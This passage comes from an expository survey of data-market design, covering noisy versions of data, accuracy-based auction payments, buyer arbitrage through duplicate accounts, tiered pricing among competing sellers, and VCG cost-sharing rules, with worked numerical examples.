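Agarwal and colleagues discuss Myerson's result that a single take-it-or-leave-it price is optimal when buyers differ in only one number. They reply that their buyers also differ in their tasks, and they cite the counterexample above. But the counterexample only shows that different features should have different prices, not that adding noise raises revenue. Agarwal and colleagues leave the best form of degradation as an open question.

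Noise helps their regret proof, which requires revenue to change smoothly with the price. With a strict cutoff, revenue from a company drops to zero as soon as the price passes its bid. Still, a platform could learn a cutoff price in much the same way, because a candidate slightly below the best price keeps all of that price's sales and earns only slightly less on each.

Selling a degraded version can raise revenue when noise lowers the data's value more for high-value buyers than for low-value ones. Suppose undamaged data is worth 100 to a hedge fund and 20 to a logistics company. With noise added, it is worth nothing to the fund but still worth 18 to the logistics company. With one version, the seller earns at most 100. With two, it can charge 100 for the undamaged data and 18 for the noisy data, and earn 118. The random-price argument fails here because the noise affects the two buyers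 differently.

Even then, buyers may find ways around the versions. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) studies buyers who already have their own data and privately know how well it performs. In one example, three AI providers want to improve the classifiers that flag harmful responses. Provider A's classifier wrongly flags 20 of 100 safe responses and misses 40 of 100 harmful ones. Provider B's wrongly flags 16 and misses 44. Both are 70% accurate, but they make different mixes of mistakes, so the seller could design a different dataset for each.

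B's dataset would correct 55% of false alarms and every missed harmful response, at a price of 0.26 (on a scale where perfect accuracy is worth 1). If A bought it without changing its classifier, A would reach 95.5% accuracy and net 0.695, slightly less than the 0.700 it gets from its own dataset. But A can first reset its classifier so that it never flags anything. That classifier is only 50% accurate, but all its mistakes are missed harmful responses, which B's dataset corrects, so A reaches 100% accuracy and nets 0.74. When the seller accounts for such adjustments, its best menu is a single complete dataset at a price of 0.30. It earns 0.30 per buyer on average, compared with 0.31 if buyers couldn't adjust their classifiers.

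Huang and colleagues prove that selling complete data at one price is optimal if the number of buyers doesn't fall too quickly as error rates rise. For classification into two categories, the density of buyers must not fall below an eighth of its value when both error rates double. A similar result holds for more categories if buyers' datasets share a clean part and differ in how their labels are contaminated. These results strongly support selling undamaged data when all buyers value a correct prediction equally, as the model assumes. They don't settle cases like the hedge fund and the logistics company, which value correct predictions differently.

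### Buyers who return and buyers who mislead

Agarwal and colleagues assume that each company visits the market once and cares only about that visit. A company that needs a new forecast every week has a reason to underbid, because a low bid this week makes a lower price more likely next week.

A buyer could get a more accurate forecast by averaging several cheap ones. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing*, give the example of a sales forecast sold in two versions. One has noise with a variance of 1 and costs 500, and the other has a variance of 2 and costs 200. If the noise is independent, the average of two copies of the cheaper version has a variance of 1, so the buyer gets the accuracy of the better version for 400.

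Myerson's rule strengthens this temptation because payments rise faster than bids. In the earlier example, one bid of 60 costs 14.4, but two accounts that each bid 30 pay 7.2 in total. Each account gets a gain of 0.24. If combining the two forecasts brings the gain above 0.36, the company does better with two accounts than with one honest bid.

The platform can resist this by reusing the same noise. For example, if it masks yes-or-no data and keeps 30% of the entries for each account, two accounts with independent masks together draw on 51% of the entries. If the platform always keeps the same 30%, the second account adds nothing. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues make a similar point about sales of records, where duplicate accounts would get overlapping data. It is harder to set prices so that no combination of cheap versions is a bargain. Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best menu of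 this kind is computationally intractable in general, though they give a method that comes close when there are few types of buyer and few possible decisions.

The truthfulness proof also covers only the bid, and takes the prediction task as given. If the company with a value of 60 corrupts the records that the platform uses for testing, so that every measured gain is half the true one, its payment falls from 14.4 to 7.2. Its forecast stays as good as before, so its net benefit rises from 14.4 to 21.6. The platform can make this riskier for the company by choosing the test records at random, because the company would then have to corrupt its training data too. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest measuring accuracy on future demand, but the company may be the only one that knows what its demand turned out to be.

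Finally, the model leaves out harm from rivals' purchases, which a single bid per unit of accuracy can't express.

### Wind farms, and sellers who decide what to collect

Energy forecasting is one of the first fields to adopt the design, which Gonçalves, Pinson and Bessa (2020) adapted to renewable power in *Towards Data Markets in Renewable Energy Forecasting*. It suits this setting well because wind farms can forecast their output much better with data from nearby sites, as *Trading Data for Wind Power Forecasting* (2021) notes. But neighboring farms often sell into the same electricity market, so it may matter here that the design doesn't account for competition between buyers. *Regression markets and application to energy forecasting* (2021) narrows the problem to a single buyer and several sellers, and Gonçalves, Bessa and colleagues (2025) add a limit on what buyers can spend in *Budget-constrained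 Collaborative Renewable Energy Forecasting Market*.

The original model also treats the data as given, since the shops count their visitors anyway. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani, 2025) lets sellers decide how much data to produce, and for which groups of people. It drops the noise, so a buyer that bids at least the price for a group gets predictions from all the data about that group, and a lower bidder gets nothing. Myerson's payment is then the price times the accuracy gain. Each group has its own price, which avoids the single-price problem across groups.

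Sellers in this market produce more data about groups that bring in more revenue or cost less to record, so they may produce little or no data about small groups. Chaintreau and colleagues study what happens if the platform accepts a dataset only when each group makes up a fixed share of it.

Suppose one seller records speech in a common language at \$1 per sample and in a rare one at \$3. Accuracy with $n$ samples is $1 - 100/n$, or zero below 100 samples, which is a learning curve the model allows. Potential revenue is what buyers would pay for perfect accuracy at the platform's chosen price.

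| Potential revenue, common and rare language | Profit without the rule | Profit with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 and \$30 | \$368 | none (the seller stops producing) |
| \$10,000 and \$300 | \$8,000 | \$6,240 |
| \$1,000,000 and \$30,000 | \$1,004,000 | \$989,400 |

In the smallest market, the rule causes speakers of the common language to lose a system with an accuracy of 0.68, and speakers of the rare language still get nothing. In the middle market, it raises accuracy for the rare language from zero to 0.80 but lowers accuracy for the common one from 0.90 to 0.80. In the largest market, it reduces the seller's profit by only 1.5%.

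Chaintreau and colleagues prove that both patterns are general. For any required shares, the rule stops all production in some market. If sellers would produce data for every group without a rule, requiring equal shares never stops production, but any other requirement can. As the revenue available from at least one group grows without limit, the sellers' and the platform's earnings approach what they would be without the rule, and no buyer ends up proportionally worse off.

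The formulas for markets with several sellers look less reliable because their derivation assumes that when one seller changes its output, all the others change theirs by the same amount, which independent firms would not do. This assumption doesn't matter with a single seller, as in the table. The model also assumes that data about one group never improves predictions for another, so it probably overstates the cost of balance for related languages. Because every seller has to meet the required shares on its own, a firm that specializes in the rare language can't take part, even if the market as a whole would be balanced.

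## Posting a price for each record

Many data providers, including those on Snowflake Marketplace and Bright Data, charge by the record and let customers buy as many as they like. A buyer doesn't have to bid, describe its prediction task or let a platform train its model. It can buy a small batch and check whether its forecasts improve before buying more, but it takes on the risk that the records turn out to be useless. Two firms that buy the same records pay the same amount, whereas under accuracy pricing, as Ray Chaudhury and colleagues point out, the firm that benefits more pays more.

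Each dataset can also have its own price, so bakery counts can cost twice as much as gym counts. Agarwal and colleagues did without separate prices because a seller with many datasets has too many possible price lists to compare. Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury, Jugal Garg, Eklavya Sharma and Jiaxin Song studied the problem in three 2026 papers. One covers a single seller with flat prices, another competing sellers, and the third prices that rise with quantity.

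### How a buyer spends its budget

In the two single-seller papers, a buyer has a budget and a value for each dataset. Half of a dataset is worth half as much as the whole. Suppose a logistics company faces these prices, in thousands of dollars:

| Dataset | Value to the company | Price | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot traffic | 12 | 6 | 2.00 |
| Pre-order counts | 6 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Search volumes | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
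| Satellite images | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

The company does best by buying the datasets with the most value per dollar first. With a budget of 12, it buys all the foot-traffic and pre-order data and spends its last 2 on half of the search volumes. Moving a dollar from foot traffic to search volumes would lose 2.00 of value and gain only 1.25. With a budget of 20, it buys those three datasets in full for 14 and keeps the other 6, because the satellite images cost more than they are worth to it.

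The seller therefore earns from each buyer either its whole budget or the total price of the datasets it finds worth buying, whichever is smaller. If buyer $i$ has budget $b_i$ and values dataset $j$ at $v_{ij}$, and the prices are $p_j$, the revenue from that buyer is

$$r_i = \min\Bigl(b_i,\ \sum_{j:\ v_{ij} \ge p_j} p_j\Bigr).$$

Total revenue is the sum of these amounts. A truck seller couldn't use this formula alone, because buyers might order more trucks than it has.

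### Finding the best flat prices

The seller only needs to consider prices that equal some buyer's value for the dataset, because the seller can raise any price between two values to the next one up without losing a customer. With 20 buyers, that leaves 160,000 possible price lists for four datasets, which a computer can check quickly, but about $10^{26}$ for 20 datasets, which is too many to check one by one.

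When buyers have limited budgets, the seller can't price each dataset separately, because money that a buyer spends on one dataset is no longer available for another. Suppose three datasets are worth 1, 2 and 3 to company A and twice as much to company B, a fourth is worth 6 to A and nothing to B, and each company has a budget of 9. At prices of 1, 2, 6 and 6, both companies spend their full budgets. This works because the values 1, 2 and 3 split into two groups with equal sums, {1, 2} and {3}. Now suppose the first three datasets are worth 1, 2 and 5 to A and still twice as much to B, the fourth is worth 8 to A, and each budget is 12. The values 1, 2 and 5 have no equal split, and the seller can earn at most 23 of the combined budget of 24.

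A seller that could always find the best prices could therefore tell whether any list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. That problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that even getting arbitrarily close to the best revenue is hard in the same sense. Their proof uses many specialist buyers, each of which wants just two datasets and would spend its whole budget on either one if the price were high enough. It also includes many ordinary buyers, who value every dataset at 1. To collect the specialists' full budgets, the seller has to put a high price on at least one dataset in each pair, but the ordinary buyers won't buy a dataset at a high price. The seller therefore wants the smallest set of datasets that includes at least one from each pair, and computer scientists already knew that this problem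 is hard to approximate closely. The proof doesn't quantify the unavoidable loss, which may be small.

A simple method guarantees at least half of the best revenue. The seller starts with every price at zero and takes the datasets one at a time in any order. For each dataset, the seller tries every buyer's value as the price and keeps the one that adds most to revenue, given the prices already set. The seller never changes a price once it is set, so the method also works when datasets arrive over time.

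The prices this method sets first can reduce the seller's total revenue. Suppose nine small firms each have a budget of 1.1 and value one dataset at 1.1 and another at 1. A large firm has a budget of 11 and values them at 10 and 1.1. If the method prices the first dataset first, it picks 1.1, which brings in 11, over 10, which brings in 10. The small firms then have nothing left for the second dataset, and the seller earns 12.1 in total. Prices of 10 and 1 would have earned 20. The method finds those prices if it starts with the second dataset, but Ray Chaudhury and colleagues also give an example where no order gives the best prices.

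A seller that has all its datasets at the start can do better with a randomized algorithm. The algorithm gives each candidate price a probability, gradually raises the probabilities that increase revenue fastest across all the datasets, and then uses them to draw the prices at random. On average it earns at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible revenue.

### Competing sellers and the undercutting cycle

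With several sellers, each one's best price depends on what the others charge. In their equilibrium paper, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues ask whether the sellers ever reach a Nash equilibrium, where no seller can earn more by changing only its own price. Buyers in their model place no value on unspent money, like a department that loses whatever is left in its data budget at the end of the year.

The main example has many poor buyers and one rich one. Suppose one seller offers a foot-traffic file and another a log of search volumes. Ten small firms have \$1,000 each, and the traffic file is worth ten times as much to them as the search log. They buy the traffic file first if it costs less than ten times the log's price, and the log first otherwise. A large firm has \$10,000 and no use for the search log. The traffic seller changes its price in steps of \$100 and the search seller in steps of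 \$10, and both avoid ties.

| Latest move | Traffic file price | Search log price | Traffic seller earns | Search seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search seller undercuts | \$10,000 | \$990 | \$10,100 | \$9,900 |
| Traffic seller undercuts | \$9,800 | \$990 | \$19,800 | \$0 |
| Search seller undercuts | \$9,800 | \$970 | \$10,100 | \$9,700 |
| Traffic seller undercuts | \$9,600 | \$970 | \$19,600 | \$0 |
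| … | … | … | … | … |
| Search seller undercuts | \$5,000 | \$490 | \$10,100 | \$4,900 |
| Traffic seller raises its price | \$10,000 | \$490 | \$15,100 | \$4,900 |
| Search seller raises its price | \$10,000 | \$990 | \$10,100 | \$9,900 |

For most of the cycle, each seller wins the small firms back with a small price cut. Once the search log costs \$490, the traffic seller would earn \$14,800 by undercutting again, but \$15,100 by charging the large firm \$10,000 and taking what the small firms have left after buying the log. So it raises its price, the search seller follows, and the undercutting starts again.

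No other pair of prices is stable either. Whichever seller the small firms go to first can raise its price until they are about to switch, so in a stable pair the traffic file must cost about ten times as much as the log. At that ratio, if the traffic file costs \$1,000 or more, one of the sellers can earn a lot more by cutting its price slightly. If the file costs less than \$1,000, its seller earns at most \$11,000 and could earn about \$19,000 by raising the price to \$10,000.

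A truck maker has no reason to start such a cycle. It already sells every truck at the market-clearing price, so a lower price would only reduce what it earns on each one. The traffic seller, by contrast, can cut its price to sell to the small firms and still sell a full copy to the large firm. In the earlier example, where the survey firm's customers chose the payments themselves, the problem was the opposite, because there were several stable outcomes.

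Ray Chaudhury and colleagues then adjusted the numbers to make the instability as severe as they could. With many small firms, they found a market where, at any pair of flat prices, at least one seller can raise its revenue by more than 36.3%. In other words, no 1.363-approximate equilibrium exists. (Ray Chaudhury and colleagues round the figure to 1.364 in their conference abstract.)

### Prices that rise with quantity

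A single seller can sometimes earn much more by charging a higher rate for later records. Suppose nine small firms each value a dataset at \$1,000 and have \$900 to spend, while a large firm values it at \$90,000 and has \$9,000. At a flat rate of \$1,000 for the full dataset, each small firm buys 90% of the data, the large firm buys all of it, and the seller earns \$9,100. At any higher flat rate, only the large firm buys, and the seller earns at most \$9,000.

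With two tiers, the seller can price the first 90% of the records at a rate of \$1,000 for the full dataset and the last 10% at a rate of \$81,000. Each small firm spends \$900 on the first tier. The large firm buys both, paying \$900 for the first and \$8,100 for the second. Every buyer spends its whole budget, and the seller earns \$17,100, which is 1.88 times the revenue from the best flat price.

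In their paper on non-linear pricing, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that rising tiers are the best way to price each dataset when buyers' values are linear. If the total price bulges upward over some range of quantities, no buyer needs to choose a quantity inside that range, because buying the quantity at one end is at least as good a deal. The seller can therefore replace the bulge with a straight line and lose no revenue. The seller can also raise each tier's rate to the next buyer's value without losing a sale, so again only rates that equal some buyer's value need to be considered.

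The seller still has to decide how much of each dataset to offer at each rate. Let $z_{tj}$ be the share of dataset $j$ that it offers at a rate equal to buyer $t$'s value. The best shares solve a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve efficiently:

$$\max \sum_i r_i \quad \text{with} \quad r_i \le b_i, \quad r_i \le \sum_j \ \sum_{t:\ v_{tj} \le v_{ij}} v_{tj}\, z_{tj}, \quad \sum_t z_{tj} = 1, \quad z_{tj} \ge 0.$$

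The two limits on $r_i$ are the buyer's budget and the total price of all the tiers the buyer finds worth buying. Flat pricing is the same problem with the added requirement that every share be 0 or 1, which makes it hard.

Optimal prices need few tiers, because some optimal solution has no more positive shares than there are datasets and buyers combined. Each dataset needs at least one positive share, so the total number of kinks (points where the rate changes) is at most the number of buyers. A seller with 100 datasets and eight buyers can therefore price optimally while charging a single rate for at least 92 of the datasets.

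As the number of buyers grows, the ratio of tiered to flat revenue in examples like the one above approaches 2. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues conjecture that the ratio is never larger, but they haven't proved it. They also measured the gap on California housing data from the 1990 census. A seller offered four datasets, on income, buildings, population and location, to buyers who wanted to predict house prices in different parts of the state. Tiers earned at most 10% more than the best flat prices in tests with up to 20 buyers, and the solutions had at most ten kinks with up to 100 buyers. They measured how useful each dataset was but made up the budgets. Since budgets cause the gap in the example, the 10% figure is weak evidence about markets where a few buyers have far more money than the rest.

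### What the seller has to know

Posted prices require little from buyers, but the linear program needs every buyer's budget and its value for every dataset. It also sets rates exactly at buyers' values, so small errors can be expensive. If the small firms in the example actually value the data at \$950, they buy nothing at a rate of \$1,000, and revenue falls from \$17,100 to \$9,000. A seller that set the first rate at \$940 would earn \$16,560, about 3% less than the maximum. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues don't say how a seller would learn the values, and a buyer's response to a posted price reveals only whether its value is above or below that price.

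The case for rising rates also depends on values being linear. In the earlier example, a logistics firm valued each one-unit fall in variance at \$1,000 and found each extra record less useful than the last. At a flat price, a seller can earn at most about \$263 from this firm, from nine or ten records. Forty records together are worth \$800 to the firm, so a seller could offer them as a package for almost that much, or about \$20 each. The seller therefore does better here with a bulk discount than with rising rates. According to Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to find the best prices for several datasets when values aren't linear.

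### Why several accounts don't get around the tiers

For physical goods, buyers can get around rates that rise with order size. If a steel mill charged more per ton for larger orders, a builder could open ten accounts and buy only the cheaper first tons on each. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues argue that this doesn't work with data, because the second account gets only records that the first already has. If the large firm opens two accounts and buys the first tier on both, it pays \$1,800 and still has only 90% of the dataset. It can get the last 10% only at the higher rate.

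As with the masked data in accuracy pricing, this works only if every account gets the same records. The seller should therefore shuffle them once, so that every part is equally informative, and then fix the order. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues describe tiers as separate blocks of records, each with its own flat price.

### Tiers among competing sellers

Tiers don't guarantee a stable market when sellers compete. Suppose two sellers offer equally good datasets to nine firms with a budget of 1 each and one firm with a budget of 11. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that whatever rising prices one seller posts, the other can respond with prices that earn it more than 10. The budgets add up to 20, so the sellers can't both earn more than 10, and at least one always has a reason to change its prices.

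A rival seller's response depends on how the first seller sets its prices. If those prices leave buyers with unspent money, the rival can copy them and add a very expensive last tier to collect the rest. If the first seller's rates climb gradually, the rival can earn more with two flat steps. If the first seller already uses two flat steps, the rival can charge a single rate just below the higher one.

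Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove a weaker result. If sellers choose rates from a fixed list, such as whole numbers of dollars, there is a set of tiered prices at which no seller can more than double its revenue by switching to a flat price. The proof starts with an imaginary market where each seller draws one flat price at random. By a standard argument, there are probabilities for these draws that no seller wants to change. Each seller then turns its probabilities into tiers, so that a 30% chance of charging \$5 becomes 30% of the records at a rate of \$5. Buyers who have spent money on a seller's cheap tiers have less left for its expensive ones, so the tiers may earn less than the random prices, but they always earn at least half as much.

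The researchers' university, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, overstated their result when it announced in *When data doesn't play by the rules* (2026) that with flexible pricing "a stable equilibrium is guaranteed to exist." A seller might still gain 90% by switching to a flat price, and the theorem doesn't limit what it could gain by switching to different tiers. The researchers defend leaving out switches to different tiers by proving that finding the best reply in tiers is NP-hard, but a seller could improve on its current prices without finding the best reply. The theorems also don't show that tiers are more stable than flat prices. Flat prices can fail to come within a factor of 1.363 of equilibrium, while tiers can always come within a factor of 2 if only switches to flat prices are considered. But flat prices might have a guarantee just as good.

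Simulations were more encouraging. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues divided a set of news headlines at random among 5 to 25 sellers. The buyers were 5 to 20 trading firms that wanted to predict stock movements on different days. The researchers trained a model on each seller's headlines to measure how useful they were to each firm. Each seller started with its records spread evenly over ten rates. In every round, it moved a tenth of the way toward its best flat price given what the others were charging. Prices settled within 137 rounds in every run, and no seller could then have earned more by charging any one of the ten rates for all its records. On average, sellers ended up using no more than two tiers.

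These markets lacked the features that drive the undercutting cycle. All the firms had the same budget, and the sellers' headlines were random slices of one collection, so no seller had a rich customer to fall back on. The slow adjustment probably also helped prevent the cycle, which depends on sellers making sudden jumps in price. A test with unequal budgets and sellers who respond at once would be more informative.

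The simulated buyers are also firms that trade on the news, and they may profit less from a headline when other traders have it too. All three papers leave this loss out, so a buyer's payment never depends on what the others buy. In the two-tier example, the seller gets \$9,000 from the large firm while selling 90% of the same records to nine others. If those sales made the data much less valuable to the large firm, the seller might not be able to charge that much.

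## Assigning features to buyers for the greatest total value

Under posted prices, sellers guess what to charge and buyers choose what to buy. Some buyers then go without features that could have been copied for them at no cost, and some features are never collected because no seller expects to recover the cost. A platform could avoid both losses by asking buyers what the features are worth and sellers what they cost, and then deciding who gets what.

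Let $S_i$ be the set of features that buyer $i$ gets and $v_i(S_i)$ its value for the whole set, since features overlap. Let $C$ be the total cost of collecting and sharing them. The platform chooses the sets that maximize welfare:

$$\sum_i v_i(S_i) - C(S_1, \dots, S_n).$$

Several buyers' sets can include the same feature.

Choosing centrally helps most when features from different sellers complement each other. In the earlier shopping-center example, suppose one shop could log the people entering and another the people leaving, each at a cost of 5. The two logs are worth 12 to a buyer together and nothing apart. Neither shop would start on its own, but a platform that knew both costs and the combined value would have both start, for a gain of 2.

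### When the data already exists

If sellers already have the data, sharing it costs nothing and no buyer minds who else has it, the best assignment gives every buyer every feature. The platform doesn't need to ask buyers for their values. But VCG payments are zero, as in the auction for the foot-traffic file, so the sellers earn nothing. Charging buyers what they bid doesn't help much, because buyers who know that supply is unlimited will bid low and expect to get the data eventually, as *Data Market Platforms* (2020) points out.

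Sometimes each additional recipient does add a cost. *Data Sharing Markets* (Rasouli and Jordan, 2021) gives the example of banks that share fraud records and take on some privacy risk with each recipient. If these costs add up across recipients, some prices lead buyers to the best assignment, for example charging each buyer exactly what it costs the seller to share with it. If a bank's records are worth 8 to one bank and 3 to another, and each share costs 4, then at a price of 4 the first bank buys and the second doesn't, which is the best outcome.

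### Sharing the cost of a new feature

A price per copy cannot do this for a collection cost, because the seller pays that cost once, however many buyers use the feature. Suppose a feature costs 12 to collect and is worth 5, 6 and 4 to three buyers. None would fund it alone, but together they value it at 15, so collecting it raises welfare by 3. The platform should collect such a feature whenever the buyers' values add up to more than its cost, and then give it to all of them.

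VCG payments remove buyers' reason to understate their values. The second and third buyers together value the feature at 10, which is 2 less than it costs. The feature is worth its cost only with the first buyer included, so that buyer pays the remaining 2. By the same calculation, the second buyer pays 3 and the third pays 1. Each payment is the cost minus the total the others reported, so a buyer that reports less pays the same, or loses the feature if it reports too little.

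The payments add up to 6, which leaves a deficit of 6. Each buyer gets a net benefit of 3, which is the entire welfare gain. The three benefits total 9, so someone outside the market has to supply the other 6. Stronger demand makes the problem worse. If a fourth buyer with a value of 10 joins, the feature would be worth collecting even if any one of the four were absent, so nobody pays anything. A buyer can also avoid paying by opening two accounts. If the first buyer reports 12 from each, neither account changes the decision, and both get the feature for free.

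The platform could charge the three buyers in other ways that do cover the 12, but each has its own defect:

| Rule | Payments | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 2, 3, 1 | The platform is 6 short |
| Shares in proportion to reported values | 4, 4.8, 3.2 | The second buyer can report 3 and pay only 3 |
| Equal shares, dropping any buyer that refuses | 4, 4, 4 | With values of 5, 6 and 3, the platform would not collect the feature |
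| VCG plus a fixed fee of 2 each | 4, 5, 3 | A buyer with no use for the feature still owes 2 |

In the third row, the buyer with a value of 3 refuses to pay 4. The other two would then owe 6 each, so the buyer with a value of 5 also refuses, and the last buyer won't pay the full 12. No one buys the feature, although it was worth 14 to the three of them together. In the fourth row, buyers must owe the fee whatever they report, since otherwise they could avoid it by misreporting.

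### Why no rule does everything

The table's four defects correspond to four properties a platform would like: a balanced budget, truthfulness, efficiency (the greatest possible welfare) and voluntary participation (nobody ends up worse off than by staying out). In general, no rule has all four. *Combinatorial Cost Sharing* (Dobzinski and Ovadia, 2017) gives a short proof of an even stronger result, which it credits to earlier work.

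Suppose a feature costs 12 to supply, whether to one buyer or two, and each of two buyers values it at 12. Serving both produces welfare of 12, while serving one produces none. A rule that guarantees any fixed fraction of the possible welfare must therefore serve both, and to cover the cost, at least one of them must pay 6 or more. Suppose instead that this buyer's value is 3. Under a truthful rule, it can't get the feature for 3 or less, because a buyer with a value of 12 would then report 3 too. So it goes without, and welfare is zero whether or not the other buyer gets the feature, although serving both would have produced 3. According to *Approximately Efficient Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, no truthful rule can guarantee a fixed fraction even if the payments only have to cover a fixed share of the cost.

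The problem also arises with a single buyer if the seller's cost is private. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed that in general no truthful, voluntary rule completes every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. If a dataset costs the seller 4 and is worth 10 to the buyer, VCG charges the buyer 4 and pays the seller 10. *Efficient Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information* (2020) notes that Vickrey had already observed this deficit. (An exception is a trade that everybody knows is worthwhile, where a fixed price between cost and value works.)

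Fan and colleagues extend this impossibility to data markets, and add that a rule with the other three properties can lose almost all of the possible welfare. But they also find that if the platform already knows the buyers' values, and the features are not complements, the buyers can cover the payments that make sellers reveal their costs, and no buyer takes a loss. In the example with values of 5, 6 and 4, the seller would get 15 and each buyer would pay its full value. This suggests that a platform with good estimates of what data is worth to its customers has a much easier problem than one that has to ask them.

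### What a balanced budget costs

A platform without a subsidy will probably give up some efficiency. Researchers often measure the loss with the social cost, which is the collection cost plus the value that excluded buyers miss. With $n$ buyers and equal shares, the social cost for a single feature is at most $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ times the lowest possible. This factor is 2.9 for ten buyers and 5.2 for a hundred. No truthful rule that always covers the cost can have a bound that grows more slowly than the logarithm of $n$. The ratio can make a large loss look small, though. In the case with values of 5, 6 and 3, equal shares lead to a social cost of 14 when 12 was possible, a ratio of only 1.17, although the buyers lose the whole gain from the feature.

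These bounds depend on being able to refuse access to individual buyers. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) considers rules that must serve everybody or nobody. Suppose ten buyers each value the feature at just under 12, and it costs 12. Somebody has to pay at least 1.2. If that buyer's value turns out to be slightly below its payment, the rule can't serve that buyer or the other nine, and the social cost is about 109 instead of 12. For decisions that need everyone's agreement, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that the chance of a group agreeing to something worthwhile falls to zero as the group grows. A likely reason is that each member's report hardly affects the decision in a large group, so members can safely claim low values, whereas a platform that can withhold the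 data can charge for access.

Dobzinski and Ovadia extend cost sharing to many features at once, where buyers care about combinations. Their rule uses VCG payments but calculates with a higher cost. For a single feature that costs 12, it counts 12 for one buyer, 18 for two and 22 for three. The payments always cover the true cost. Three buyers with values of 10 pay 4 each, whereas ordinary VCG would charge them nothing. But three buyers with values of 8 pay 6 each, a total of 18 for a feature that costs 12. With values of 5, 6 and 4, the platform doesn't collect the feature, because their total of 15 is less than 22. If collecting features together never costs more than collecting them separately, the social cost is at most twice the equal-shares bound.

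Rasouli and Jordan propose settling part of the VCG imbalance in data quality instead of money. When the platform would have a surplus, it adds noise to some participants' data rather than paying the surplus out. When it would have a deficit, it improves the data participants receive. Because improving data is expensive, in a second version the platform gives everybody slightly noisy data at first and compensates participants by removing some of the noise. The remaining noise reduces welfare. The method suits banks that exchange records, since each wants better data, but it is less suitable for a seller that needs cash to cover collection costs.

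### How much data to collect

The same reasoning applies to the amount of data. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Selling Data as a Digital Good with Scaling Valuations*, study a seller that produces records at a constant cost $c$ each. They assume that $x$ records are worth $v_i x^\alpha$ to buyer $i$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, so returns diminish as the dataset grows. The seller should keep adding records until the buyers' combined gain from one more equals its cost, which gives

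$$D = \left(\frac{\alpha \sum_i v_i}{c}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Li and colleagues maximize the seller's profit, not welfare. Their formula is the same except that it replaces each $v_i$ with a smaller number, the virtual value, which allows for the discount a seller must leave buyers to keep them honest. If a buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30, its virtual value is $2v_i - 30$. Buyers with negative virtual values get nothing, and all the others get the whole dataset. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a cost of 1 per record and values of 20, 24 and 16, the outcomes are:

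| What happens | Records collected | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Each buyer commissions its own | 100, 144 and 64 | 308 |
| The largest buyer's records go to everyone | 144 | 576 |
| The seller maximizes profit | 225 | 675 |
| The platform maximizes welfare | 900 | 900 |

The profit-maximizing seller charges the three buyers about 238, 266 and 226 for the same 225 records.

Deciding how much data to produce is harder when buyers arrive one at a time. Suppose 100 buyers each have a value of 2, which the seller knows and can charge in full. A seller that considers only the current buyer produces one record and earns 199 from all of them. A seller that plans for all 100 from the start produces 10,000 records and earns 10,000. A fixed production plan can also do badly. If a single buyer has a 1% chance of a value of 100 and otherwise has no use for the data, a seller with the best fixed plan earns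 0.25 on average, while one that waits to see the buyer's value earns 25.

Li and colleagues combine the two approaches. The seller first produces an amount based on expected demand, then produces more whenever one buyer's demand alone justifies it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this earns at least a sixth of what a seller with full knowledge of demand would earn. The guarantee falls to only about 0.3% at $\alpha = 0.8$, so it is a poor guide to how well the method would work in practice.

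The power law probably exaggerates the benefit of pooling demand, because it lets value grow without limit, while a forecast's accuracy cannot exceed 100%. In the earlier speech example, where accuracy is $1 - 100/n$ with $n$ samples, going from one buyer to 100 identical ones multiplies the best dataset size by 10. Under the power law with $\alpha = 0.5$, the same change multiplies it by 10,000.

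### One buyer per feature

Some sellers want each feature to go to a single buyer. Suppose the values of two buyers are as follows:

| | X only | Y only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Buyer B | 4 | 4 | 7 |

In an open sale, both buyers get both features and welfare is 14. With exclusive assignment, the maximum welfare is 10, which the platform achieves by giving X to A and Y to B. Each buyer now deprives the other of a feature, so VCG payments are positive again, with A paying 3 and B paying 1. The platform collects 4 in total, but welfare is 4 lower than in the open sale. Exclusivity would have to raise both buyers' values by 40% to match the open sale's welfare.

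Exclusivity also makes the calculation much harder. In an open sale of existing data, the platform can consider each buyer separately. With exclusive assignment, three buyers and 50 features allow about $7 \times 10^{23}$ assignments. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) proves that finding the best one is NP-hard even with two buyers. In the proof, the first buyer values each feature at some whole number, and the second values it at twice that number, up to a total of $2t$. Moving a feature to the second buyer therefore raises welfare until that buyer reaches the limit, and lowers it afterward. Welfare is highest when the second buyer's features have numbers that add up to exactly $t$. Deciding whether such a set of features exists is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

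The platform also has to learn each buyer's value for every combination of features, which is about a million numbers per buyer for 20 features. According to Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, a manageable amount of communication is enough to find the exact best assignment if the features are gross substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one never reduces demand for another. For broader classes of values, the communication needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. VCG payments depend on the exact best assignment, so computing them can take just as much communication.

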